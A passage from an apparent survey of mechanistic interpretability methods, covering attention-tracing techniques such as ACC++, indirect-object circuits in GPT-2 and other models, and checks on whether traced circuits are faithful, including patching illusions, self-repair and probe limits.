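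One feature in the fifth layer shows how an intervention can mislead. On sentences like "The dog that the woman sees", setting the feature's activation at the last word strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs, so it looked like part of the pathway for agreement. But in ordinary runs, its activation followed the grammatical number of "woman" rather than "dog", the noun that the next verb has to agree with. The feature could affect plural verbs, but the model wasn't using it for agreement on these sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a candidate feature also has to take clearly different values in the contexts where it should and shouldn't be active.

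Another feature, in the output of the same layer's attention heads, contributes to plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. A few extra words can therefore bring another feature into the pathway, even for a rule as simple as subject-verb agreement.

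## Tracing why attention moves information where it does

When a short text mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". Its attribution graph has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" directly to the output. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out that this edge explains very little. The model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but the edge doesn't show why it attended to that token rather than another, which is the interesting question.

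The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what moved between positions but not why. This is a serious limitation when comparing contexts, because a graph for one prompt doesn't show which edit to the prompt would make the same head attend to a different token.

### Queries, keys and competition

A head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$ starts with a score. The head multiplies the residual stream at $i$ by one matrix to get a *query* vector and the stream at $j$ by another to get a *key* vector. The score is their dot product:

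$$S_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top\, \Omega\, x_j, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\sqrt{R})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(S_{im}/\sqrt{R})}$$

$R$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. Training fixes $\Omega$, so only the streams $x_i$ and $x_j$ vary with the prompt.

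Each stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the score is a sum over pairs of them. If $o_{c,i}$ is the output of component $c$ at position $i$, then

$$S_{ij} = \sum_c \sum_{c'} o_{c,i}^\top\, \Omega\, o_{c',j}$$

Each term is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose one component writes a signal at position $i$ that matches names. That signal does not affect the score at $j$ unless another component has marked $j$ as a name. A signal's effect on attention therefore depends on what is present at a different position.

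Softmax makes positions compete for attention. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1 after the division by $\sqrt{R}$, the higher-scoring one gets 88 per cent of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 4 reduces that share to 26 per cent. A signal that raises every score by the same amount does not change the shares.

### How ACC++ works

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a tracing method built around this arithmetic. ACC stands for attention-causal communication, and ACC++ refines a 2025 method by Franco and Mark Crovella. It works on the original model and needs only one forward pass, without a transcoder or a corrupted prompt. Given a head that attends strongly from $i$ to $j$, ACC++ searches for a small set of signals without which the head would not have attended there.

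The method begins by splitting the head's matrix with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Omega = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top \qquad \text{so that} \qquad S_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (x_i \cdot u_r)\, \sigma_r\, (v_r \cdot x_j)$$

Each $r$ acts as a separate channel. The head reads direction $u_r$ at the attending position and direction $v_r$ at the attended one, then multiplies the two readings together and scales the result by the fixed strength $\sigma_r$. Earlier work suggested that a head uses few channels at a time. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that when a head in GPT-2 attended strongly to a token, a small, consistent set of channels supplied most of the score. A completely different set dominated when the head was not attending.

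ACC++ then pairs every upstream component with every channel. Each pair is a candidate signal, and its contribution to the score of position $m$ is

$$C_{(c,r),m} = (o_{c,i} \cdot u_r)\, \sigma_r\, (v_r \cdot x_m)$$

The sum of these contributions over all candidates exactly equals the head's scores. The 2025 method chose components and channels separately, which produced broader signals that were harder to interpret.

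To rank the candidates, ACC++ uses integrated gradients, the averaging of slopes that Marks and colleagues applied to features. It scales all the scores up from zero to their true values and measures each candidate's influence on the attention to $j$ along the way:

$$IG_{c,r} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}} \int_0^1 p_j(t) \left( C_{(c,r),j} - \sum_{m \le i} C_{(c,r),m}\, p_m(t) \right) dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the attention pattern when every score is multiplied by $t$. The subtracted sum accounts for competition. A candidate that raises all positions equally gets no credit, because the two terms in the bracket cancel.

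Next, ACC++ removes the highest-ranked candidate, recalculates the attention, and repeats until the attention to $j$ falls below a threshold of $k/n$. Here $n$ is the number of positions the head could attend to, and $k$ is usually between 1.5 and 2.5. With 15 positions and $k = 2.5$, removal stops once the head gives $j$ less than about 17 per cent of its attention. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit. The same procedure finds signals on the key side, where it removes a candidate from all the competing positions at once.

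To build a whole circuit, the method starts from the components that directly raise the answer's logit. It explains each attention pattern among them, moves to the heads that supplied the signals, and continues upstream until no patterns are left to explain. This takes five to ten seconds per prompt on ordinary processors for the smaller models, and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma-2-2B.

### The indirect object task

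Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ mainly on *indirect object identification* (IOI), probably the most studied task in circuit research. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the correct answer is "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and others published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and sorted its heads into six main classes. Some heads respond to the repeated name, *S-inhibition heads* make later heads attend less to it, and *name mover heads* attend to the other name and copy it to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes that this work mapped the heads but didn't establish what the underlying computations mean.

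ACC++ produced much smaller IOI circuits than its predecessor, particularly in the largest model:

| Model | Nodes, old method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, old method | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller circuits overlap with previously published circuits about as well as the old ones did. They also still pass the method's own test, in which removing the chosen signals must push the attention below the threshold. That test is a calculation on one head at a time, so it doesn't show that the signals matter for the answer. However, intervening on the signals in the models changed IOI performance more than intervening on random signals did, even though the interventions barely changed the residual stream.

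The test of interpretability behind the last column of the table is fairly lenient. One language model wrote a short description of each signal from the 40 snippets of text that matched it best. Another then judged whether the description fitted each of 20 of those snippets and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the description fitted the matching snippets significantly more often than the random ones. Median accuracy was 70 per cent in GPT-2, 65 per cent in Pythia and 60 per cent in Gemma, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. SAE features scored 76 per cent in earlier work. The decline from GPT-2 to Gemma is a concern for using the method on much larger models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

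### One head, two name orders

Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, Franco and colleagues could test whether a model uses the same circuit every time. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings, some naming the recipient first, as with Mary above, and others naming the giver first. They described each circuit by its edges and the channels those edges use, then grouped prompts with similar circuits.

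GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording made no clear difference within either group. Pythia's circuits split mostly by wording. Gemma's circuits didn't split clearly by either, though they tended to separate loosely by name order. All three models do the task, so how a circuit varies across prompts seems to depend on the model as well as the prompts.

The researchers then picked the most typical circuit from each of GPT-2's two groups and compared the signals reaching each head. Both circuits include head 9 of layer 9, or (9,9), which is one of the name movers. Its query-side signals in the two circuits pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative), and its key-side signals were nearly unrelated.

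In the giver-first example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". The same signal also appears on text such as the "2" in a list of numbered variables. Head (8,6) writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head (9,9) attends from "to" to "Kelly". In the recipient-first example, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so a second-item signal can't identify it. Head (9,9) instead receives more general signals about parallel structure and repetition. In both examples, a "proper noun" signal also helps direct the head's attention to the name.

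Head (9,9) copies the recipient's name in both circuits, but the reasons it attends to that name differ. A comparison of heads alone would miss this difference and count (9,9) as a stable part of the pathway. It would also miss similarities between different heads. Head (3,2) in the giver-first circuit receives almost the same query-side signals as head (4,7) in the recipient-first one, so the two seem to perform similar functions. Head (5,9) receives nearly identical signals in both circuits.

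This detailed comparison uses one representative prompt per group, and the two prompts differ in wording as well as name order. Wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between the groups, because GPT-2's circuits didn't divide by wording in the larger sample. The verbal descriptions of the signals are less reliable, since a language model wrote them by summarising text snippets.

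In a smaller example, context adds a step in Pythia. Its circuits for "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station" are very similar, but in the second, head (4,5) also acts on the final "to". That prompt contains "to" twice, and the researchers suggest that the model needs the extra step to identify which one introduces the recipient.

### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment with 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits for all four languages shared most of their heads and MLP blocks, but the signals between these components partly differed. The circuits in mGPT grouped first by name order and then by language, but those in Gemma-2-2B grouped by language alone.

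More closely related languages had more similar circuits. In mGPT, the average distance between two languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with their syntactic distance and 0.88 with their distance on the family tree. In Gemma, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. However, four languages make only six pairs, and these aren't independent because each language appears in three of them. Three of the four are Romance languages, so a contrast between English and the rest could produce much of the correlation. The evidence that models reuse components with language-specific signals is stronger than the evidence that the signals follow linguistic relatedness.

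In a translation example, attention adds a new source to the pathway. The prompt is "Mary gave me a book and a card" followed by the beginning of the same sentence in French, up to "un livre et une". Gemma assigns "carte" a probability of 99 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent without the English sentence. In the trace, two heads attend from "une" to the English word "card" and contribute about 19 per cent of the traced push towards "carte". Neither head appears in the trace for the runner-up, "lettre".

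### Where an ACC++ trace stops

ACC++ doesn't explain why an MLP block wrote the signal that a head later used. In Gemma's trace for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the MLP block in layer 17 adds a signal at "is" that makes head (18,5) attend to "Dallas", and the head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The trace explains the head's attention, which a graph with frozen attention can't do, but it doesn't identify what the block responded to at "is". Since MLP blocks supply signals to many heads, a trace can miss context dependence that enters through them.

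The threshold is also a rule of thumb. The researchers chose the range for $k$ by plotting attention weights and finding where the curve bends, and used 2.5 for the English IOI prompts and 1.5 for the multilingual ones. A lower value gives a larger graph. Comparisons between circuits traced with the same value are reasonably safe, but the absolute number of edges depends as much on the threshold as on the model.

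### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores with SAE features instead of singular directions. If feature $a$ has activation $z_a$ and direction $d_a$, the score becomes

$$S_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b z_a(x_i)\, z_b(x_j) \left( d_a^\top\, \Omega\, d_b \right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

They call the individual terms *query-key attributions*. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion to separate the bracketed part, which depends only on the weights, from the activations that vary with the prompt.

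For "Aunt Sally", the most relevant heads attend to names in general, and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally", but only as an input to the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This required editing between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many edits were enough, probably because unedited heads otherwise compensate. Freezing attention can therefore make a pathway look easier to break than it is.

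Another experiment compared two prompts, one asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow and the other whether it is red. Features on "banana" feed a "plausible properties" feature in the first case and a "discordant statements" feature in the second, and the differences between the banana features don't explain why. The difference comes from the attention heads. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour matches the fruit, another set does so when it doesn't, and each set writes something different at the destination. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input to these heads flipped the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly when the model checked whether 18+5=23.

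This method has drawbacks that ACC++ avoids. It needs SAEs for every layer, and Kamath and colleagues put them on the residual stream so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. Otherwise, the number of possible routes through heads would grow exponentially with the distance between two features. However, this placement makes edges through MLP blocks nonlinear, so they may hold only very close to the prompt under study. Query-key attributions also explain a score rather than the final share of attention, and finding the important competitors still takes manual inspection, whereas ACC++ includes competition in its ranking. On the other hand, features tend to be easier to interpret than singular directions, and Kamath and colleagues can trace them through MLP blocks.

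### Replacing the attention layer

Both methods keep the model's own heads, which may be poor units of analysis for the same reason neurons can be. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained *multi-token transcoders*, whose features move between positions using a mixture of the original heads' patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence of *attention superposition*, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads and one head takes part in several behaviours. But these transcoders copy their attention patterns from the model, so they can't explain how the patterns form.

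In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the attention patterns as well. Their replacement layer, Lorsa, is trained to reproduce an attention layer's output using thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, it replaces each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active on any token. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads they examined were spread over several original heads.

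In the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. An original attention head would have mixed such signals.

Although He and colleagues could reduce what each head writes to one direction, performance dropped when they simplified the queries and keys in the same way, so they kept those at their original size and had groups of heads share them. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from query-key features with one direction on each side. The reconstruction was poor, and about a thousand features for repeated sequences accounted for nearly all of it. These results seem to conflict with ACC++, where most signals use a single channel.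 They probably differ because ACC++ only has to find enough signals to bring one attention weight below a threshold, which is much easier than reproducing a whole pattern.

He's group has since combined Lorsa with transcoders, so that both attention and MLP layers have sparse replacements. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including the feature pairs that contribute to each attention pattern.

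### Attention that barely depends on content

Some heads attend similarly whatever the text is about, so freezing their patterns hides less. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that spread their attention widely and whose scores depend only weakly on content. The denominator in their softmax stays fairly stable across ordinary texts. Gibson therefore measured it on one sample text, treated it as a constant and approximated the six heads' combined output as a weighted sum over the surrounding words. Gibson used this approximation to find a neuron that distinguishes British from American spelling. For some of the heads, the denominator differed on programming code, because code contains either unusually many common function words or very few.

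Constant and conditional attention can also share weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces that can span several heads. One query piece matters on 96.7 per cent of tokens, and together with a key piece that matters on 99.8 per cent, it makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention. The same query piece also works with a key piece that matters on only 16 per cent of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, to direct attention back to the most recent of these tokens.

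## Checking that a traced pathway is one the model uses

When two prompts give different attribution graphs, the model may have processed them differently, or the tracing tool may have worked better on one than the other. The scrambled malware request is an extreme case. Error terms made up so much of its graph that the graph would differ from that of a normally spelled request even if the model processed both requests the same way.

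The choice of tool also affects the trace of a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced why their 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". When they used a cross-layer transcoder, 61 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through features rather than error terms, compared with 37 per cent when they used a separate transcoder for each layer.

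One precaution is to measure the tool's accuracy separately on everything being compared. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models of four sizes, using two kinds of transcoder. One type of circuit was missing from the smallest model. Poor reconstruction by the transcoder is an unlikely explanation, because the smallest model's replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time.

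### Three things a circuit can get right

Researchers often score a circuit by its *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's behaviour that it reproduces on its own:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours a plural verb over a singular one. Its value is $m(M)$ in the full model, $m(C)$ when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ when they ablate the circuit as well. If these are 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. Marks and colleagues scored their verb circuits this way. A score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower $m$.

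The score also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier work in which seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method greatly changed faithfulness scores. Because researchers usually average scores over prompts, a circuit can score well even if it mixes two mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts.

A high score shows that a circuit is *sufficient* for the behaviour. To show that it is *necessary*, researchers ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact and check that the behaviour fails. If a model uses two pathways and either can produce the answer alone, neither is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues often find mechanisms working in parallel like this, so they consider necessity too strict a requirement.

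A circuit can pass both tests and still be wrong about the intermediate steps. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that selecting circuits only for small size and good task performance can produce misleading explanations. A stricter test is to change something inside the model and check whether the circuit predicts the result. Ameisen and colleagues call this agreement *mechanistic faithfulness*. This test is arguably the most relevant for comparing contexts, because a new context also changes the activations that a pathway operates on.

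### Constrained patching

To test an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the original model and measure the effect on later features and the output. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and adding its output at each of them could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already alter what the model computes at layer 3.

Their solution is *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers and multiply the feature's activation by some factor, such as −1 to reverse it. They calculate how this would change each MLP output in the range from its value in an undisturbed run, and hold the outputs at the new values. After the range, the model computes its MLP outputs as usual, with attention patterns still frozen. Knock-on effects through MLP blocks can therefore appear only after the range.

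The choice of range affects the result. In the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the features for "Analytics" influence the answer mostly through other features in layer 13 and later. Extending the range increases the effect until shortly before layer 13, then shrinks it because the patch holds the intermediate steps fixed. For each group of features, the researchers used the range with the largest effect on the output, which makes the results look somewhat better than a range fixed in advance would.

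Some of the agreement is also almost automatic. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C. With attention frozen, the link from A to B is a fixed linear calculation, so suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B. It is more informative to check whether C and the output then change as predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. In a broader test, they applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

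These discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The predicted direction of change became less accurate gradually, but the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause. The comparison also leaves out errors from changes in attention, because attention was frozen in both models. A difference between two contexts that appears only at the end of a long chain is therefore much weaker evidence than a difference in a single link.

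### Reconstruction error

Large error terms are the most visible sign that a dictionary has missed something. The biggest transcoders had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A small error does not guarantee that the features are right. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test model built so that researchers know the true directions its units write. A transcoder reproduced the output with a normalised error of only 0.01, but the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. An SAE did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

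Small errors compound across layers, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures accuracy separately for single layers and for the whole model. Its transcoders reconstructed individual MLP outputs about as well as some neuron-based replacements did, but they changed the full model's predictions substantially more than any of the neuron-based replacements did.

### The right output by the wrong steps

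Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of a transcoder that matches a layer's output by a different mechanism. The layer takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data copies of a single input, $p$, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detects $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$, although the original layer has no such feature. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three.

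A small change to the input reveals the problem, even though the outputs on $p$ itself don't. Lowering $x_1$ slightly from 1 lowers only $y_1$ in the original layer, but in the transcoder it also weakens the special feature, which lowers that feature's contribution to $y_2$ and $y_3$. Olah tried penalising differences between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder during training. These are matrices of slopes showing how each output responds to each input. The penalty largely removed the special feature in the toy model. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model with superposition.

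The Copenhagen graphs suggested that a cross-layer transcoder can leave out steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built model that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs, and one neuron in the second layer combines their results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

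where $e$ to $h$ are the outputs of the first four neurons. The transcoder reproduced the correct outputs on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, including a separate feature for each of the four inputs where the answer is "true".

This error would mislead anyone comparing contexts. On those four inputs, the transcoder produces the answer with four different features, so the pathway seems to change each time, even though the original model uses the same second-layer neuron for all four.

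The researchers argue that training encourages such shortcuts, because letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had a similar number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. These results are only indirect evidence of shortcuts, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models, but they are a good reason to check an important cross-layer graph against one made with ordinary transcoders or neurons.

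### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look irrelevant if other components make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This effect is now commonly called *self-repair*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across several model families and sizes on ordinary text, though the repair was usually incomplete. It occurred even when some heads in the last layer were ablated, although no later attention or MLP layers could compensate for them.

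The effect is large in the indirect object task from the previous section. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name mover heads from GPT-2 small. The model's preference for the correct name fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

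To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much a component's ablation effect grows once the main set $S$ is gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating component $u$ in the intact model, $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the change from ablating it after removing $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score no longer identified the backups.

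A more recent explanation is that many compensating components aren't switching on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four chat models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' activations gradually and measured what later units contributed to the correct answer. They found a roughly straight line:

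$$E_r(\lambda) = own_r + \gamma_r\, \lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal values and −1 when they have their values from a matched statement with the opposite answer. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later unit is a *counterweight*, meaning that it supports the answer less as the main signal gets stronger. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted the units' responses at intermediate doses left out of the fit.

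This could explain why some backups look dormant. If $own_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, a unit contributes nothing at the normal dose because its response to the main signal cancels $own_r$, but it contributes 1.0 when the signal is reversed. But the evidence comes mostly from one kind of question, and the straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

The idea of a dose also reveals a problem with comparing ablations across prompts. If $v$ is the value that replaces a neuron's activation, $m$ the midpoint between its values on the two matched statements, and $\Delta$ the second value minus the first, the dose is

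$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on two prompts, but its value on the matched statement is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the first prompt and −0.5 on the second. In dose units, the same ablation is four times as far below the midpoint on the first prompt as on the second. This alone could explain any difference in the results.

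### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Patching can also have the opposite problem and make an unused direction look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this happens when researchers patch along one direction instead of replacing a whole activation. The patched activation is

$$h_{patched} = h_{base} + \left( v \cdot h_{source} - v \cdot h_{base} \right) v$$

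where $v$ is a direction of length one. Suppose there are two dimensions, the base run has the activation (−1, 0), and the source run has (1, 0). The patch uses the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections onto this direction are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying that difference by $v$ gives (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 1).

The second dimension was zero in both runs, but the patch has made it nonzero. If later layers ignore the first dimension and respond to the second, the output will change even though neither dimension contributed to the difference between the original outputs. Makelov and colleagues built a small network where this happens. A third dimension carries the real signal, and the output is twice the second dimension plus the third. The base run gives −1 and the source run gives 1. After the diagonal patch, the third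 dimension is still −1 but the second has become 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. This matches the source run, so the patch appears to have changed the real signal when it has not.

They found the same illusion in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They trained a direction in an MLP block's neurons so that patching along it would change which name the model preferred. Patching along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, although patching the whole block slightly increased it. Then they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. That part can't affect the block's output, so removing it should make little difference if the direction is genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. For a direction in the residual stream, a similar test reduced the effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

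Later work suggests that unnatural activations are common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular kinds of intervention, including reconstruction with an SAE, moved activations away from the values a model normally produces. This is often harmless, because later layers may not respond to the difference. But it can activate hidden pathways, or cause changes that appear only in contexts that weren't tested. A patch that works on one set of prompts therefore needs testing on the other contexts in the comparison.

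*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. If researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. In one small Qwen model, patching a learned direction for the sentiment of film reviews moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Patching the rest of the state must therefore move the answer about twice as far as patching the whole, in the opposite direction.

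Most of this excess came from training directions to have the largest possible effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a whole-state patch at the same place. Even the residual-stream direction found by Makelov and colleagues had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, which scored 123.6 per cent. The direction may still be genuine, but by that standard its score overstates how much the model relies on it.

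### Represented but not used

Researchers often train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, it is tempting to conclude that the network uses the quantity. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this directly with small transformers trained to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the correct answer is

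$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The number 255 in base 16 has a digit with value 15 in position 1. The obvious way to find the digit in position $D$ of a number $N$ in base $B$ is to calculate $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by $B$. The three trained networks averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases they hadn't seen.

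Probes suggested that the networks used this method. At the token for $D$, a probe could predict $B^D$ perfectly and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. But some of these quantities were nearly as easy to predict before the networks were trained, so a successful probe doesn't necessarily reflect a learned step.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions receive from the token for $D$. Blocking attention from the answer positions to that token in every layer cut accuracy to 32 per cent, so the networks do use this connection. Blocking it only from the fifth layer onwards had almost no effect. They then replaced the information passing through the connection with that from a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs. The quotient depends on all three, so if the connection carried the quotient, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer.

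| What differed in the donor prompt | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The connection therefore carries $D$, and the answer positions do not seem to use the quotient stored at the same token. A search for a small sufficient circuit supported this conclusion. The circuit used about a fifth of the possible attention connections, kept 93.4 per cent accuracy, and brought $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the answer positions by mostly separate routes.

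Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the networks may still calculate a quotient there. The networks are also small and do only one task, so large language models may behave differently. But the donor test is useful in any model, because it checks whether information travels along a particular connection as well as whether it is present.

### An order for the checks

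It makes sense to start with quick checks that can rule out a problem with the tool, and to run them in every context the comparison will include.

1. Measure the dictionary's reconstruction error and the share of influence that passes through error terms. If these differ much between contexts, improve the dictionary or use neurons before interpreting any difference in the graphs.
2. Trace a few prompts again with another tool, such as ordinary transcoders in place of cross-layer ones. Different attribution methods can disagree even on a single prompt, so a difference between contexts should appear with both tools.
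3. Patch the whole state at the place under study. Treat a larger effect from any learned direction there as a warning, and repeat the patch without the parts of the direction that later layers can't read.
4. Calculate the circuit's faithfulness with at least two kinds of ablation, and look at the scores for individual prompts as well as the average.
5. Ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour fails. If it survives, search for backups before deciding that the circuit is unimportant, and check whether the ablation removed a similar amount of signal in each context.
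6. Write down what the pathway predicts at least two steps after an intervention, then test it in the original model. Keep the new activations within the range the model normally produces, and run the test both with attention frozen and with it free to change.
7. If the explanation depends on a quantity that a probe found, replace the information on the relevant connection with information from donor prompts that change one input at a time.

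## Measuring how much of a pathway recurs across prompts

Two prompts for the same task rarely produce identical circuits, so researchers need a way to measure partial overlap. The amount of overlap depends heavily on which components they count. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that 88.6 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit recurred across prompts for the same task when the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons.

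### Overlap, consensus, reuse and specificity

*Jaccard overlap* compares two circuits directly. It is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. The scores in between are lower than people tend to expect. For example, two circuits of equal size that share half their parts score 0.33.

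A thousand prompts give almost half a million pairs, so it is often easier to compare each circuit with a summary of them all. The *consensus circuit* at threshold $P$ contains every part that appears in at least that share of the per-prompt circuits $C_1, \dots, C_n$:

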